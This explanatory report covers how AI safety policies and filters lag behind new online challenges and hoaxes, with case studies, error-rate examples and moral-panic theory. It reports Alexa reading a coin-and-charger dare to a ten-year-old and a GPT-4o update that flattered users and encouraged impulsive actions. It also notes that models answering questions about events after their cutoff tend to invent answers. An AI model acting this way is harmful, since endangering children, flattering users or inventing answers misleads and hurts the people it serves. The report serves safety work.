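# Keeping AI safety policies current with new online dangers and hoaxes

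## Why can an AI system miss a danger that appeared last week?

A safety policy for an AI model or online platform is a set of written rules for what the system must refuse, remove, limit or answer with care. People write these rules, and train models to follow them, based on the dangers they already know about. New dares, scares and rumours can appear and spread on social media within days, so a chatbot or content filter may encounter one months before its makers have given it any information about it.

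On 26 December 2021, Kristin Livdahl posted on Twitter that Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa, had just suggested a dangerous challenge to her ten-year-old daughter. They had been copying exercises from a physical education teacher on YouTube, and the girl wanted another one. According to 9to5Mac's *Amazon responds after Alexa encourages dangerous penny challenge*, she asked Alexa to "tell me a challenge to do". Alexa replied with instructions it had found on the web for touching a coin to the exposed prongs of a half-inserted phone charger, which can cause electric shock and fire.

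The deadly challenge that Alexa read out to a 10-year-old came from an article warning parents to keep their children away from it. The headline began "Watch Out, Parents", and one line after the words Alexa read, the writer had added "Obviously, do NOT attempt this!" The Independent's *Why Amazon Alexa told a 10-year-old to do a deadly challenge* reported that Our Community Now, the Colorado site that published the article, later complained that Alexa had taken the description "without proper context of the situation".

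Amazon's support staff replied to Livdahl within a few hours, and by late Monday she wrote that the company seemed to have fixed the error, according to SiliconANGLE's *Amazon releases update after Alexa issues dangerous ‘challenge’ to child* (2021). Amazon appears to have stopped Alexa from suggesting challenges. When the writer at 9to5Mac tried similar requests, Alexa offered a Fortnite game or a definition of the word "challenge". *Amazon Alexa Apparently Suggested That a Family Take Part*, from the radio station 92.9 NIN, also reported that Alexa no longer suggested any challenge. These accounts give no evidence that Alexa had become better at distinguishing a warning about a dangerous challenge from an invitation to try it.

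The danger was not new, either. The Jerusalem Post dated the source article to January 2020. That same month, a fire captain in Provo, Utah, posted a TikTok video telling people not to try it, according to East Idaho News' *Amazon’s Alexa tells 10-year-old child to touch penny to exposed plug socket* (2021). Alexa retrieved a web page with the right information but did not understand what the page was for. Today's language models read context far better than a keyword-matching assistant from 2021, so an exact repeat is less likely, but finding a text and judging it are still separate abilities, and a system can fail at either.

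### The training cutoff

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Claude, gets most of its knowledge from text that its developer gathers before training. This text ends at a date called the training cutoff. Training and testing take time, so a model is already somewhat out of date when it is released. *Claude Fable 5*, a model reference page from the AI company Anthropic, gives a cutoff of January 2026 and a release date of 9 June, about five months later. Anthropic's page for the next version, *Claude Fable 5.1*, gives June 2026 and 1 September. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives a cutoff of 30 April 2026.

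The gap grows as long as the model stays in service. Anthropic has said it will not retire Fable 5 before June 2027, when the newest text in its training data will be more than sixteen months old. WTVR's *Viral ‘Beat the Sign’ challenge has teens speeding through intersections, officials warn* (2026) reported that officials warned in late November 2026 about a dare called "Beat the Sign", in which teenagers speed through road intersections. None of these three models could have learned of that warning in training.

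A stated cutoff is also an inexact guide to what a model knows. In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) asked a large set of models 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025, scored each answer from 0 to 2 against the correct one, and used a statistical method to find the event dates at which scores suddenly dropped. The average score of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 dropped twice, from 1.25 for events up to February 2023 to 0.93 for events from then until December 2024, and then to 0.05 for later events. The declared cutoff of January 2025 matched the second drop but did not reflect the first.

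A model's knowledge can be older than its stated training cutoff implies. *Dated Data* (2024) traced this mismatch to flaws in the removal of duplicate pages and to web archives that hold much older material than their dates suggest. A trend from the last months before the cutoff may therefore barely appear in the training data.

A model can give the wrong date when asked for its cutoff. xAI's Grok-4 gave November 2023, a year earlier than the date that Pęzik and colleagues measured, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B gave a date two years too early. GPT-OSS-120B also declined only 32% of the questions about events after its measured cutoff, compared with 95% for Claude Sonnet 4. This result is more worrying for safety, because a model that tries to answer a question about something absent from its data will probably make up an answer.

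### The layers of a deployed system

An AI system combines a trained model with the standing instructions, separate classifiers, web search and human reviewers that a company adds, and these parts change at different speeds.

Changing a trained model requires more training. The two Fable releases came twelve weeks apart, which is fast for the field but slow compared with how quickly a TikTok dare spreads. Training a large model on a little new text every week is often impractical, and it risks catastrophic forgetting, in which new material damages knowledge or skills the model already had.

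A company gives its model standing instructions in a system prompt, which is ordinary text inserted at the start of every conversation. The company can rewrite this text in an evening. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) shows three versions for a single model, dated 24 July, 30 October and 9 November. The October version adds a passage on children's medicines that tells the model to look up the product's label and, if it cannot find the label, not to give a dose from memory. All three also include a short notice about events of June 2026, with the remark that Claude knows about them "only from this notice". A company could describe last week's dare to a model in the same way.

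These updates apply to Anthropic's own apps but not to the API, which other businesses use to build products on the model, according to Anthropic's *System prompts*. Outsiders also cannot see all the instructions in force. In *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics*, Willison (2026) found signs of further unpublished instructions for tools such as web search, though his evidence was partly the model's own description of its prompt.

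A classifier is a separate model that labels whether a message, post or answer breaks a rule. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, for example, lists two products with the same capabilities, but Mythos 5 comes without the safety classifiers and goes only to selected organisations. A company can therefore replace a classifier without changing the main model, but building one the traditional way is slow. *Harmful content can evolve quickly* (2021), from Facebook's owner Meta, put the usual time at several months, because people had to collect and label thousands or even millions of examples of each new type of content. Meta was introducing a system that needed far fewer examples, and a press report carried by Machine Learning Times said it cut the time from six months to about six weeks. Those figures are five years old. Newer systems can change faster because they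 take a rule as plain text (a policy prompt) or compare each item with a stored case library, but *Beyond One-Size-Fits-All* (2025) still described conventional classifiers as struggling with new categories of harm unless someone pays to retrain them.

Web search needs no update, since a new page becomes available as soon as the search engine indexes it. But Pęzik and colleagues point out that a model may not recognise that a question depends on recent events, or may get incomplete results when it does search. The Alexa case shows that a system can also find the right page and still give a bad answer. A company can manually block a bad answer in about a day, as Amazon did, but this fixes only that answer.

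Human reviewers can follow a new instruction as soon as they have read it, but they can check only a limited volume of material. Amazon told reporters that people check "an extremely small sample" of Alexa requests. Classifiers also depend on human work, and Meta's took months because people had to label examples.

### A new act, a new name and a false story

A challenge is an act that people film themselves doing and dare others to repeat. The ice bucket challenge is a harmless example given in *What are dangerous online hoaxes and challenges*, Zoe Hilton's page on Hwb, the Welsh government's education site. Hilton, of the safeguarding agency Praesidio, uses "dangerous challenge" only for challenges that can cause serious injury. A hoax challenge is a frightening story about a challenge or "game" that does not exist as described, and it spreads mainly through warnings. In the typical story,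 a hidden figure orders children to complete a series of tasks that ends in self-harm.

A fixed system can fail in different ways depending on what is new, and one case is a new dangerous act. In July 2026 officials on Long Island warned of the "NeeDoh challenge", a TikTok dare with a gel-filled toy that had left some children badly burned, according to ABC7 New York's *Nassau County officials warn of TikTok challenge with dangerous consequences for kids* (2026). A filter that looks for weapons, drugs or fire is unlikely to react to the name of a toy. A language model is more likely than the filter to recognize the danger, at least if the user describes the act, because general knowledge about heat and skin may be enough. If the user asks only for fun things to do with the toy, the request contains no sign of the danger.

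When an old danger gets a new name, an AI system already has the relevant information but may not connect it to the name. Any current model can explain why speeding through an intersection kills people, but the name "Beat the Sign" mentions neither cars nor speed. The "Benadryl Challenge" is easier to recognize because its name includes the medicine, and an existing rule on overdoses already applies. Doctors and police said that challenge had returned in 2026, according to Boggs (2026), *Doctors warn of dangerous resurgence of 'Benadryl Challenge' following deaths*. Veiled wording can be harder to catch than any name. Meta gave the example "Does that guy need all of his teeth?", a hint at violence that older classifiers might have missed because few labelled threats mentioned teeth. Blocking a phrase is a weak defense because the same danger can have several names, as with the coin-and-charger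 dare, which circulated as both the "penny challenge" and the "outlet challenge".

An AI system can also make the opposite mistake and believe a false story. In late August 2026, a "Cat in the Hat" scare spread through American schools. On 31 August, LEX 18's *Flemingsburg Police* (2026) reported that police in Flemingsburg, Kentucky, had found no credible threat to local schools. A day later, ABC News' *What parents should know about the 'Cat in the Hat'* (2026) described warnings from police and schools after the arrest of a teenager in Colorado. By 11 September, the scare had reached three Long Island school districts. Yanes's *Island Trees, Plainedge, Seaford school districts targeted* (2026) described it as a hoax made of AI-generated videos and pictures of the Dr. Seuss character threatening schools.

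The posts and the arrest were real. A model without search would have had no record of either. Search would have returned many official warnings, which are easy to read as confirmation that schools were in danger. A filter on the phrase would have blocked parents asking whether it was safe to send their children to school.

### Four steps between a trend and a safeguard

Before a safeguard can work, someone has to notice the trend, judge whether it is real and how serious it is, write a rule, and put it into effect in one of the layers. If these four steps happen one after another, the total delay is the sum of the time each takes, so shortening an already short step barely reduces it.

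In the Alexa case, about 23 months passed between the published warnings of January 2020 and Livdahl's tweet, which seems to be how Amazon noticed the danger. The rest of the process took about a day and a half. At Meta in 2021, the main delay came later, because the company could need six months to enforce a new rule automatically after writing it.

OpenAI has published unusually exact dates for an incident of its own, which concerned a faulty model update and no online trend. In April 2025 the company released a version of GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the sequence:

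- The rollout finished on Friday 25 April, and staff watched early use for two days.
- By Sunday they had judged the behaviour unacceptable, and late that night they changed the system prompt.
- On Monday they began to restore the previous model, which took around 24 hours.

Four days is probably close to the best case, because OpenAI knew what had changed and when, and had every reason to look. AI companies get no such notice of a new online dare. Restoring an older model also helps only against a bad update, since the older model knows even less about a new trend. The judging step had already gone wrong once before the launch, when some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off and OpenAI went ahead because its measurements and trial users were favourable.

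### Counting the errors

Even after a rule takes effect, the system still makes two kinds of mistakes. A false positive is a harmless item that the system flags, and a false negative is a harmful item that it misses. Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful, and recall is the share of harmful items that the system flags. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), so it is low if either one is low.

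The invented counts below start with 1,000 messages, 20 of them harmful. Then 50 more messages arrive that mention a new dare by name. Of these, 10 are from people who want to try it and 40 are from worried parents, teachers and people who are just curious.

| Situation | Harmful, flagged | Harmful, missed | Harmless, flagged | Harmless, passed | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
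| Before the dare | 15 | 5 | 25 | 955 | 38% | 75% | 0.50 |
| Dare appears, filter unchanged | 15 | 15 | 25 | 995 | 38% | 50% | 0.43 |
| Filter blocks the dare's name | 25 | 5 | 65 | 955 | 28% | 83% | 0.42 |

In the first row the filter labels 97% of messages correctly, but a filter that flagged nothing would score 98%. Harmful messages are rare, so accuracy is not very informative. In the second row precision is unchanged, so a company that reviewed only flagged messages would see no sign of trouble. Blocking the name catches all ten new harmful messages but also stops forty harmless ones, and F1 falls slightly further because it gives turning away a worried parent the same weight as letting a dangerous dare through. A company deciding whether to block the name has to set those weights itself.

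## Which past online challenges were real dangers, and which were not?

How much each kind of mistake matters depends on how dangerous the dare is, and companies have usually had to judge that before anyone had counted the injuries. Over the past two decades, children have died doing roughly what the warnings described, but parents and police have also been alarmed by games that researchers could hardly find anyone playing. American doctors are currently worried about the "Benadryl challenge". Overdoses have certainly happened, but it is unclear what part a challenge played in them.

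### The choking game

In the choking game, young people cut off oxygen to the brain for a few seconds of euphoria. Children played it long before TikTok existed, though since about 2021 it has circulated there as the "blackout challenge". *Unintentional Strangulation Deaths from the "Choking Game" Among Youths Aged 6–19 Years*, published by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in February 2008, was the first national count of deaths and lists 82 probable cases between 1995 and 2007. Most of the dead were boys, the average age was 13, and nearly all had been alone. In 39 of the 42 cases where news reports recorded whether the parents had known of the game beforehand, they had not.

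Death certificates do not separate choking-game deaths from other accidental strangulations, so CDC researchers searched newspaper archives and two websites that warned about the game. They counted only deaths for which a news report described something like the game. The newspaper search alone yielded 49 of the 82 deaths.

The yearly totals are hard to interpret for the same reason. CDC found three deaths or fewer in every year through 2004, then 22 in 2005, 35 in 2006 and nine in 2007. The game may have become more popular, but it had also appeared on national television, and CDC could not tell whether deaths had increased or only reports of them. The two websites opened in 2005 and 2006, which would have raised the count in those years.

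The ages of the dead are better evidence that the danger was real. Choking-game deaths peaked at 13, while suicides by hanging or suffocation rose steadily through the teens to 19. If reporters had merely been giving suicides another name, the two groups should have looked more alike. (Reporters may have been readier to believe in a game when the child was young, so this is not conclusive.)

Deaths were rare compared with the number of players. In a 2006 survey of one Ohio county, 11% of those aged 12 to 18 said they had played the choking game. The 82 deaths occurred across the whole country over 13 years. In the seven years from 1999 to 2005, there were 5,101 recorded suicides by hanging or suffocation in the same age range. Even if the CDC missed most of the choking-game deaths, the game caused a small share of deaths by hanging or suffocation.

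No comparable official count seems to have followed. In 2022 Bloomberg Businessweek linked the blackout challenge to the deaths of at least 15 children aged 12 or under in 18 months, and of five more aged 13 or 14. Some of the families have sued TikTok. Journalists compiled this death count too, so it cannot show whether TikTok made the game more common or made its victims easier to find.

### Laundry pods

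The laundry pod challenge grew out of a joke about how much detergent capsules look like sweets. In January 2018, some teenagers filmed themselves biting into the capsules. The American Association of Poison Control Centers reported that its members had handled 39 intentional exposures among 13- to 19-year-olds in 2016, 53 in 2017, and 39 in the first fifteen days of 2018. A week later, the 2018 total was 86.

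The warnings described a real increase, but they drew attention to a small part of the problem. In 2017 the same centres had handled more than 10,000 exposures among children aged five or younger, about 200 for every intentional teenage case. Nearly all of those children had found a pod at home and had not seen any video.

Good evidence arrived within two weeks because poison centres record each call as it comes in, with the caller's account of the substance, the person's age and whether the exposure was deliberate. However, the counts can include exposures that caused no injury and deliberate exposures that were not part of a dare. People may also be more likely to call about something they have just seen on the news.

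### Blue Whale and Momo

In the Blue Whale story, an anonymous "curator" gives a teenager increasingly harmful tasks over 50 days, ending with suicide. BuzzFeed News' *This Is How A Teenager's Suicide Sparked Panic* traced the alarm to November 2015, when a Russian girl posted a goodbye photograph on the social network VK shortly before she killed herself. She had shared posts about depression from pages on the site. In May 2016 the Russian newspaper Novaya Gazeta linked about 130 child suicides to such groups, and tabloids abroad picked up the story. BuzzFeed News found no concrete proof that any child who died had been playing a game.

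Some researchers still treated the game as real. Khattar, Dabas and colleagues (2018), in *White or Blue, the Whale gets its Vengeance*, wrote that curators probably talked to players by direct message, which outsiders could not see. The team could study only public posts with hashtags that would-be players used to attract a curator. This account makes the game's existence almost impossible to disprove, because the absence of visible curators looks like a sign of their secrecy.

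The largest study of the posts came from a team at CDC and MITRE, a non-profit research organisation. Sumner, Galik and colleagues (2019), in *Temporal and Geographic Patterns of Social Media Posts*, collected 95,555 public posts and articles dated from January 2013 to June 2017. A classifier sorted them into three groups and agreed with human analysts on 86% of a sample of 200:

| Kind of post | Share |
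|---|---|
| Users warning against the game | 52.0% |
| News and official reports | 19.7% |
| "Pro" posts | 28.3% |

The "pro" group included anyone who expressed curiosity, encouraged others or said they were taking part, so its 27,032 posts don't show how many people played.

The order of events does not quite fit the idea that warnings alone created Blue Whale. "Pro" posts were the most frequent kind at the start of 2017. Users' warnings grew from early March, and news coverage did not surge until May. Many young people were evidently curious about the game before most news outlets had covered it. As for whether that curiosity led to injuries, Sumner and colleagues wrote that the risk was "currently not known" and that reports of harm came largely from relatives. The earliest post in their data dates from March 2014, twenty months before the death that started the panic, so the search terms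 may have caught something unrelated.

A later study, *Examining the Self-Harm and Suicide Contagion Effects of the Blue Whale Challenge* (2020), looked at 60 YouTube videos, 1,112 comments on them and 150 Twitter posts. Warnings were the most common theme, and actual participants were again hard to find among the videos. We would expect this if the challenge were a hoax, but also if real players had been ordered to keep quiet.

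The story had some basis in fact. In 2017 a Russian court jailed a young man who had used VK groups to incite minors to suicide. But nobody has produced good evidence of a worldwide game with a fixed list of tasks. As late as March 2019, Lincoln Daily News reported that nobody knew for sure whether the game had existed or had been an elaborate hoax.

In February 2019 British schools and police forces warned that Momo, a figure with bulging eyes, was appearing in children's videos and messages and ordering children to hurt themselves. The picture of Momo showed a sculpture that a Japanese artist had exhibited in 2016. YouTube said it had seen no evidence of videos promoting a Momo challenge. The NSPCC, a British child protection charity, had received more calls about Momo from journalists than from parents. All of this was public by the end of the month, about two weeks after a local Facebook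 post set off the British alarm. No one has since verified an injury.

### A real group that resembles the Blue Whale story

In September 2023 the FBI warned the public about online groups that force minors to harm themselves. The best known is 764, a loose network that a Texas teenager started in 2021. Its members look for vulnerable children on games and chat services and win their trust. Once they have a compromising image, they threaten to send it to the child's family or friends unless the child obeys. They may eventually demand self-harm on camera, and some members have pushed victims towards suicide. By spring 2025 the FBI had more than 250 investigations connected to the network.

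Much of what 764 does resembles 2017 newspaper accounts of Blue Whale, in which a hidden person gives a child orders, the orders get worse, and the child tells nobody. Members of 764 need not have copied that story. Blackmail tends to escalate by itself, because each new recording gives the blackmailer more to threaten the child with and makes the next demand harder to refuse.

764 differs from Blue Whale, as newspapers described it, in ways that matter for recognising a case. A child does not go looking for 764 and sign up for a game, and there is no list of 50 tasks. Police have also found victims, recordings and a network of perpetrators for 764, which they never found for the Blue Whale game in the newspaper reports.

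A model trained on articles from 2019 would have learned that stories about strangers who set children self-harm tasks are hoaxes. That was close to the truth for Blue Whale and Momo, but applying it to a child who describes 764 would be a disastrous mistake. A company could make the same mistake by writing "Blue Whale is a hoax, reassure the user" into its safety policy. The policy should instead record the narrower finding that researchers could not verify the game called Blue Whale. That finding doesn't show whether somebody is threatening the child who is asking for help.

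Advice from Samaritans, a British suicide prevention charity, works whether or not a challenge is a real danger. Its *Sharing information about online challenges, games and trends* suggests letting children show what they are playing or looking at instead of asking about a challenge by name. Asking by name may draw a child's interest to the challenge or keep the child from mentioning a different, more serious problem.

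### The Kia and Hyundai thefts

Car theft is easier to measure than most dares because owners file insurance claims regardless of the thief's motive. TikTok videos showed how to start certain Kia and Hyundai cars without a key. These cars had no immobiliser, a device that stops the engine from starting unless it detects the right key. In February 2023 the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), announced that the two makers would offer free anti-theft software. NHTSA's *Hyundai and Kia Launch Service Campaign to Prevent Theft* put the number of cars involved at about 8.3 million and attributed at least 14 crashes and eight deaths to the challenge.

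In September 2022, the Highway Loss Data Institute, which analyses insurance records, published a comparison of 2021 theft claims for cars of model years 2015 to 2019. Kias and Hyundais without immobilisers had 2.18 claims per 1,000 insured vehicle years, 80% more than the 1.21 for the rest of the industry (Fortune, 2023).

This is strong evidence that thieves were choosing these cars, but weaker evidence of TikTok's role, since the videos became a national sensation only in the summer of 2022, when the theft rate was already high. The underlying weakness was the missing immobiliser, which the videos revealed to people who might never have discovered it themselves.

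Even the number of deaths is uncertain. Safety Research & Strategies' *The Hyundai Kia Theft Mayhem Continues; SRS Keeps NHTSA Apprised* called the regulator's figures an undercount. The firm said the media had reported 42 crashes, 27 injuries and 21 deaths between June 2021 and the date of the announcement. No single body appeared to be keeping an official count. The firm's total also covers stolen cars in general, so some of the thieves may have had no interest in a challenge.

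### The Benadryl challenge

The Benadryl challenge dares people to take far too much diphenhydramine, the active ingredient in Benadryl and several other allergy and sleep medicines, and to film the effects. It appeared in 2020, and TikTok took down videos and removed the hashtag that May, but in August a teenager in Oklahoma died after an overdose. Science-Based Medicine, a site that examines medical claims, wrote that the challenge had "maybe" claimed its first victim, and much of the later evidence is similarly uncertain.

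Overdoses among teenagers have become more frequent in several states. Washington Poison Center's *Significant increase in youth diphenhydramine overdoses* (2026) gives an average of 32 cases a month among 13- to 19-year-olds in 2025 and 52 a month in the first three months of 2026. The director of Georgia's poison centre told WSB-TV (2026) that it had handled 278 cases so far in 2026, up from 170 in the same period of 2025.

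The national figures are less clear. America's Poison Centers (2026) counted 6,179 teenage cases involving diphenhydramine alone in the first five months of 2026 and described this as more than double the number a year earlier. But Fox News (2026) reported yearly totals from the same organisation's advisory of 10,068 for 2024 and 13,284 for 2025. On these figures, the monthly average rose from 1,107 in 2025 to 1,236 in early 2026, an increase of only 12%.

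Both statements can be true only if there were far more cases per month later in 2025 than at the start. If the first five months of 2025 produced fewer than 3,090 cases, the other seven must have averaged more than 1,450 a month, and the 2026 rate would then be lower than the rate in late 2025. The organisation may have used different definitions for the two comparisons. The 32% rise from 2024 to 2025 is the safer figure to rely on.

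America's Poison Centers also attributed the increase to teenagers who take the drug on purpose to get high. It classed 13.2% of the 2026 cases, or about 816, as intentional abuse, up from 7.3% in 2020. If the total really had doubled, abuse could explain at most about a quarter of the extra cases. Staff may well miss some abuse because they depend on what callers tell them, but something else must account for a large part of the total. Washington Poison Center pointed out that young people also overdose on the drug to harm themselves or attempt suicide, which is one likely explanation.

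Getting high is also different from taking part in a challenge. A teenager may read on a forum that the drug causes hallucinations and try it alone, without being dared or filming it. If the teenager overdosed, social media would have contributed, but removing videos of the challenge might not have prevented it.

The timing is the best evidence that the Benadryl challenge directly increased misuse. According to the Minnesota Department of Health's *Intentional Benadryl Misuse* (2026), calls to the state's poison centre about intentional use by people under 25 were close to zero before 2020 and rose steeply once the challenge appeared. But the pandemic began the same year and changed much else in teenagers' lives. The American Academy of Pediatrics (2025) reported research from Oklahoma whose lead author, Noelia Swymeler, said that trends such as this one were fuelling misuse. Her view deserves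 attention because she treats young patients, but a rise in cases after a video appears cannot by itself show how many of the patients had seen it.

### The deaths of June 2026

On 8 June 2026 a Connecticut agency confirmed that three children had died of apparent diphenhydramine overdoses within two months. Connecticut Public's *3 CT children die of apparent overdose as 'Benadryl challenge' spreads online* (2026) mentioned the deaths and the challenge together in its headline, although the article said the agency had not confirmed a connection. Two days later, after many questions from journalists, the agency clarified that it "cannot confirm such a connection" (Connecticut Office of the Child Advocate, *Diphenhydramine and Safe Storage*, 2026). It also urged parents to lock medicines away and listed services for children in a mental health crisis, which would be useful advice whatever caused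 the deaths. Najib (2026) said in the headline of *3 Connecticut children die from apparent diphenhydramine overdoses* that no link had been confirmed.

So far, only the drug links these deaths to the trend, and an earlier death in Connecticut shows that the drug alone is weak evidence. A 12-year-old girl died there in March with a lethal amount of diphenhydramine in her blood, and in July investigators still did not know how she had taken it, according to FOX 5 DC's *Stepdad accused of sex assault as cops widen probe* (2026). Police were conducting a criminal investigation into her case.

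In Oklahoma, a 15-year-old girl died that June after taking the medicine and suffering seizures. Her father first suspected her asthma, then warned other parents about online challenges. WOWO's *Oklahoma Father Warns of Dangers After Teen's "Benadryl Challenge" Hospitalization* reported while she was still in hospital that doctors believed her condition "may be linked" to the trend. The headline of The Nightly's *US teen declared brain dead passes away after viral Benadryl TikTok challenge* omitted that uncertainty. The evidence of a link to the trend is stronger here than for the Connecticut deaths, because her doctors and her father both pointed to it, but neither account establishes what she had watched or whether anyone had dared her.

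The weakest connection is in Yonkers, New York, where a 12-year-old boy choked to death on a doughnut at school on 10 June. Police investigated whether he had been copying a TikTok dare to eat food in one bite. *Yonkers student's death after choking on donut at school prompts questions, investigation* (Solis, 2026) quoted the police commissioner: "We don't know if that played a role here." Yonkers Times' *Yonkers Mourns the Death of 12-Year-Old Jacob Medina* noted that some media were already making the unverified claim that he had taken part. Children also choke on food without any dare, so the way he died is almost no evidence that he was attempting one.

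### What ties an injury to a trend

To attribute an injury to a challenge, an investigator needs evidence that the person knew of the challenge and was acting on it. A recording on the person's phone is among the strongest evidence. Statements from friends and relatives can also be strong, but they vary, as two deaths in the CDC report show. One 13-year-old girl had told a cousin that she had recently played the choking game at school. After a 13-year-old boy died, several teenagers told a counsellor that others had played it at local parties. The cousin's account is stronger evidence because it links the girl herself to the game, whereas the teenagers' accounts show only that other people in the boy's area had played it.

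Routine records seldom show whether an online challenge played a part in a poisoning or death. Poison centres log the substance and the apparent reason for taking it, and death certificates give the cause and manner of death, but neither has a standard place to record what the person had been watching. Official statistics are also slow. Sumner and colleagues put the usual delay for data on deaths, emergency visits and surveys at one to two years.

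Counts of deaths from online challenges are likely to miss some deaths and wrongly include others. The CDC warned that medical examiners who have never heard of the choking game may record a death from it as suicide. Once a challenge is famous, unrelated deaths are more easily attributed to it, because reporters ask about it after every similar death and can turn an official's "we are looking into it" into a headline. An increase in attributed deaths may therefore reflect the challenge's fame rather than the number of people attempting it.

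### Sorting the cases

The table groups cases by the harm the evidence supports. The Benadryl entry is in the first group because of the overdoses, regardless of how many the challenge caused.

| Group | Case | Best evidence | When it became available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real and widespread | Kia and Hyundai thefts | Theft claims 80% above other makes; at least 8 deaths by NHTSA's count | September 2022 to February 2023 |
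| Real and widespread | Benadryl challenge | 13,284 teenage cases involving the drug alone in 2025; the challenge's share unknown | First reports in 2020, best counts in 2026 |
| Real but rare | Choking game | 82 probable deaths in 13 years | 2008 |
| Real but rare | Laundry pods | 86 intentional teenage exposures in three weeks | January 2018 |
| Real but rare | 764 and similar groups | More than 250 FBI investigations | From 2023 |
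| Mostly invented | Blue Whale | One related conviction; no verified game as described | From 2017, with doubts still open in 2019 |
| Mostly invented | Momo | No verified injury | Within about two weeks, February 2019 |

Some differences between the real dangers and the hoaxes were visible early. Detergent, an overdose and a car without an immobiliser are dangerous in ways anyone can check, regardless of who posted the video. Blue Whale and Momo depended on an unseen stranger with extraordinary control over children, and the people who passed on the warnings could not produce the messages the stranger had supposedly sent. The source of the reports was another clue. Poison centres were counting patients exposed to detergent in January 2018, whereas most of the calls the NSPCC received about Momo came from journalists.

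Other evidence took years to gather. Nobody could compare the ages of choking-game victims with those of people who died by suicide until enough deaths had occurred, and the breakdown of Blue Whale posts appeared two years after the panic peaked. The insurance comparison for Kias and Hyundais came out more than a year after the first reported death.

A company relying on the early signs would also have been wrong about 764, which does involve unseen strangers with power over children. A company that waited for doctors to report cases would have been slow to act on the choking game. CDC found no mention of it in the medical literature before 2000, five years after the earliest death on its list.

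## Why do exaggerated trends spread so easily?

In the first days of a scare, almost everything a company can learn about it comes from news reports and official warnings. These can be badly exaggerated even when something real has happened. Sociologists call the result a moral panic, a surge of public alarm out of proportion to the evidence for the supposed threat. Much of their theory grew out of a case involving bored teenagers at an English seaside resort.

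### The mods and rockers

In *Folk Devils and Moral Panics* (1972), Stanley Cohen studied the reaction to the mods and rockers, two British youth groups that at first differed mainly in their clothes and way of life. The trouble started in Clacton on Easter Sunday 1964. Groups of young people scuffled, threw stones, broke windows and wrecked some beach huts, and one boy fired a starting pistol into the air. Police made 97 arrests. The next day, every national newspaper except *The Times* carried a leading report, under headlines such as "Day of Terror by Scooter Groups".

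Cohen compared the coverage with local newspapers, court records, council figures and what witnesses told him. Only about a tenth of the Clacton offenders faced charges involving violence. The local authority put the damage in Clacton at £513, and the damage cost less at each of the three resorts that had similar trouble at Whitsun, seven weeks later. When deckchair hires in Brighton fell by 8,000 compared with the previous Whitsun, a local newspaper blamed the young visitors. But the temperature had dropped by 14°F that day after a night of rain, and the miniature railway had 2,000 more passengers.

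Some of the exaggeration came from ordinary reporting habits. If one boat overturned, reporters wrote "boats". They sometimes described the same incident twice so that it looked like two, and editors used the word "violence" in headlines for stories that involved none.

Cohen adapted his stages from research on disasters such as floods and hurricanes. In the warning stage, people come to expect trouble. The impact is the event itself. In the inventory, people take stock of what happened, which most of Britain did by reading about it. In the reaction, the public, police, courts and politicians respond to the event as the inventory described it, so a mistake in the inventory can affect everything that follows.

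Journalists also predicted more trouble. Television interviewers asked teenagers about their plans for the next bank holiday. Newspapers could make a story even out of a quiet weekend, as the Daily Mirror did in 1965 with the headline "Hastings – Without Them". Local councillors and police officers made the predictions more credible by telling reporters what they would do "next time". Editors, bishops and politicians condemned the behaviour, while experts offered diagnoses and remedies, often based only on second-hand accounts.

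A false impression could last for years. After magistrates in Margate fined a boy £75, newspapers reported that he had offered to pay by cheque, which made him sound rich. Three days later he admitted that he had no bank account and had never signed a cheque, but few papers printed the admission. At a magistrates' conference in 1968, someone told Cohen the cheque story as an example of young people too rich for fines to affect.

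### How a reaction can produce more of the behaviour

A flood warning has no effect on the flood, but a prediction of fighting can attract people who want to fight or watch. Cohen drew on a model called deviancy amplification, in which punishing a group leads it to break more rules. The criminologist Leslie Wilkins had set out the steps:

1. Some people do something unusual, and others decide that it deserves attention and punish it.
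2. The punishment cuts the group off from conventional society.
3. Its members begin to see themselves as more deviant and join others in the same position.
4. They break more rules.
5. The authorities punish them more severely, and the cycle starts again.

Throughout this process, most people know the group only through the media, so they react to a stereotype. Cohen found some support for the model at the resorts. The main rivalry at Clacton had been between Londoners and local youths, and the division into mods and rockers hardened later, partly because of the publicity. Adults also came to look, including a man who told a reporter that he and his wife had brought their 18-year-old son to see "what all this fun is".

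Cohen did not think amplification was inevitable, because a group can ignore its label. He also criticised Wilkins for not explaining why one step should lead to the next. There is stronger evidence from the resorts that publicity drew spectators and changed how the groups saw themselves than that it increased violence.

Amplification can be simpler with online dares. Reporting on, warning about or condemning a dare can introduce it to new people, even if nobody punishes or isolates a teenager. A teenager may first hear of a dare from a school's letter about it. But publicity doesn't explain all of the spread, since many young people were posting about Blue Whale before most news outlets had covered it.

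### The five criteria, applied to Momo

Cohen described how a panic unfolds. In 1994, Erich Goode and Nachman Ben-Yehuda wrote a checklist for recognising one. Critcher (2008), in *Moral Panic Analysis*, treats the two approaches as the British and American versions of the theory. Garland, in *On the Concept of Moral Panic*, and a University of Wisconsin-Parkside Library guide both summarise the checklist's five criteria. The table applies them to the British alarm of February 2019 about Momo, the figure said to order children to hurt themselves.

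| Criterion | What it requires | Evidence from the Momo alarm | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concern | A reported event or behaviour makes people anxious | Schools and police forces issued warnings | Yes |
| Hostility | People treat the supposed culprits as "folk devils" | The warnings described a cruel stranger, but nobody identified a real one | Partly |
| Consensus | The negative reaction is broad and unified | Schools and police gave similar warnings, but YouTube said it had seen no such videos | Briefly |
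| Disproportion | The alarm exceeds the threat | No one has verified an injury | Yes |
| Volatility | The alarm appears and disappears suddenly | A local Facebook post led to national warnings and public doubts in about two weeks | Yes, at least for the sudden start |

The evidence of concern is stronger for institutions than for parents, who called the NSPCC about Momo less often than journalists did. The amount of coverage therefore probably overstated how frightened families were. The mixed result on consensus is not unusual. Goode and Ben-Yehuda wrote in the second edition of *Moral Panics* (2009) that panics usually take hold in particular parts of society and leave other people puzzled by the concern.

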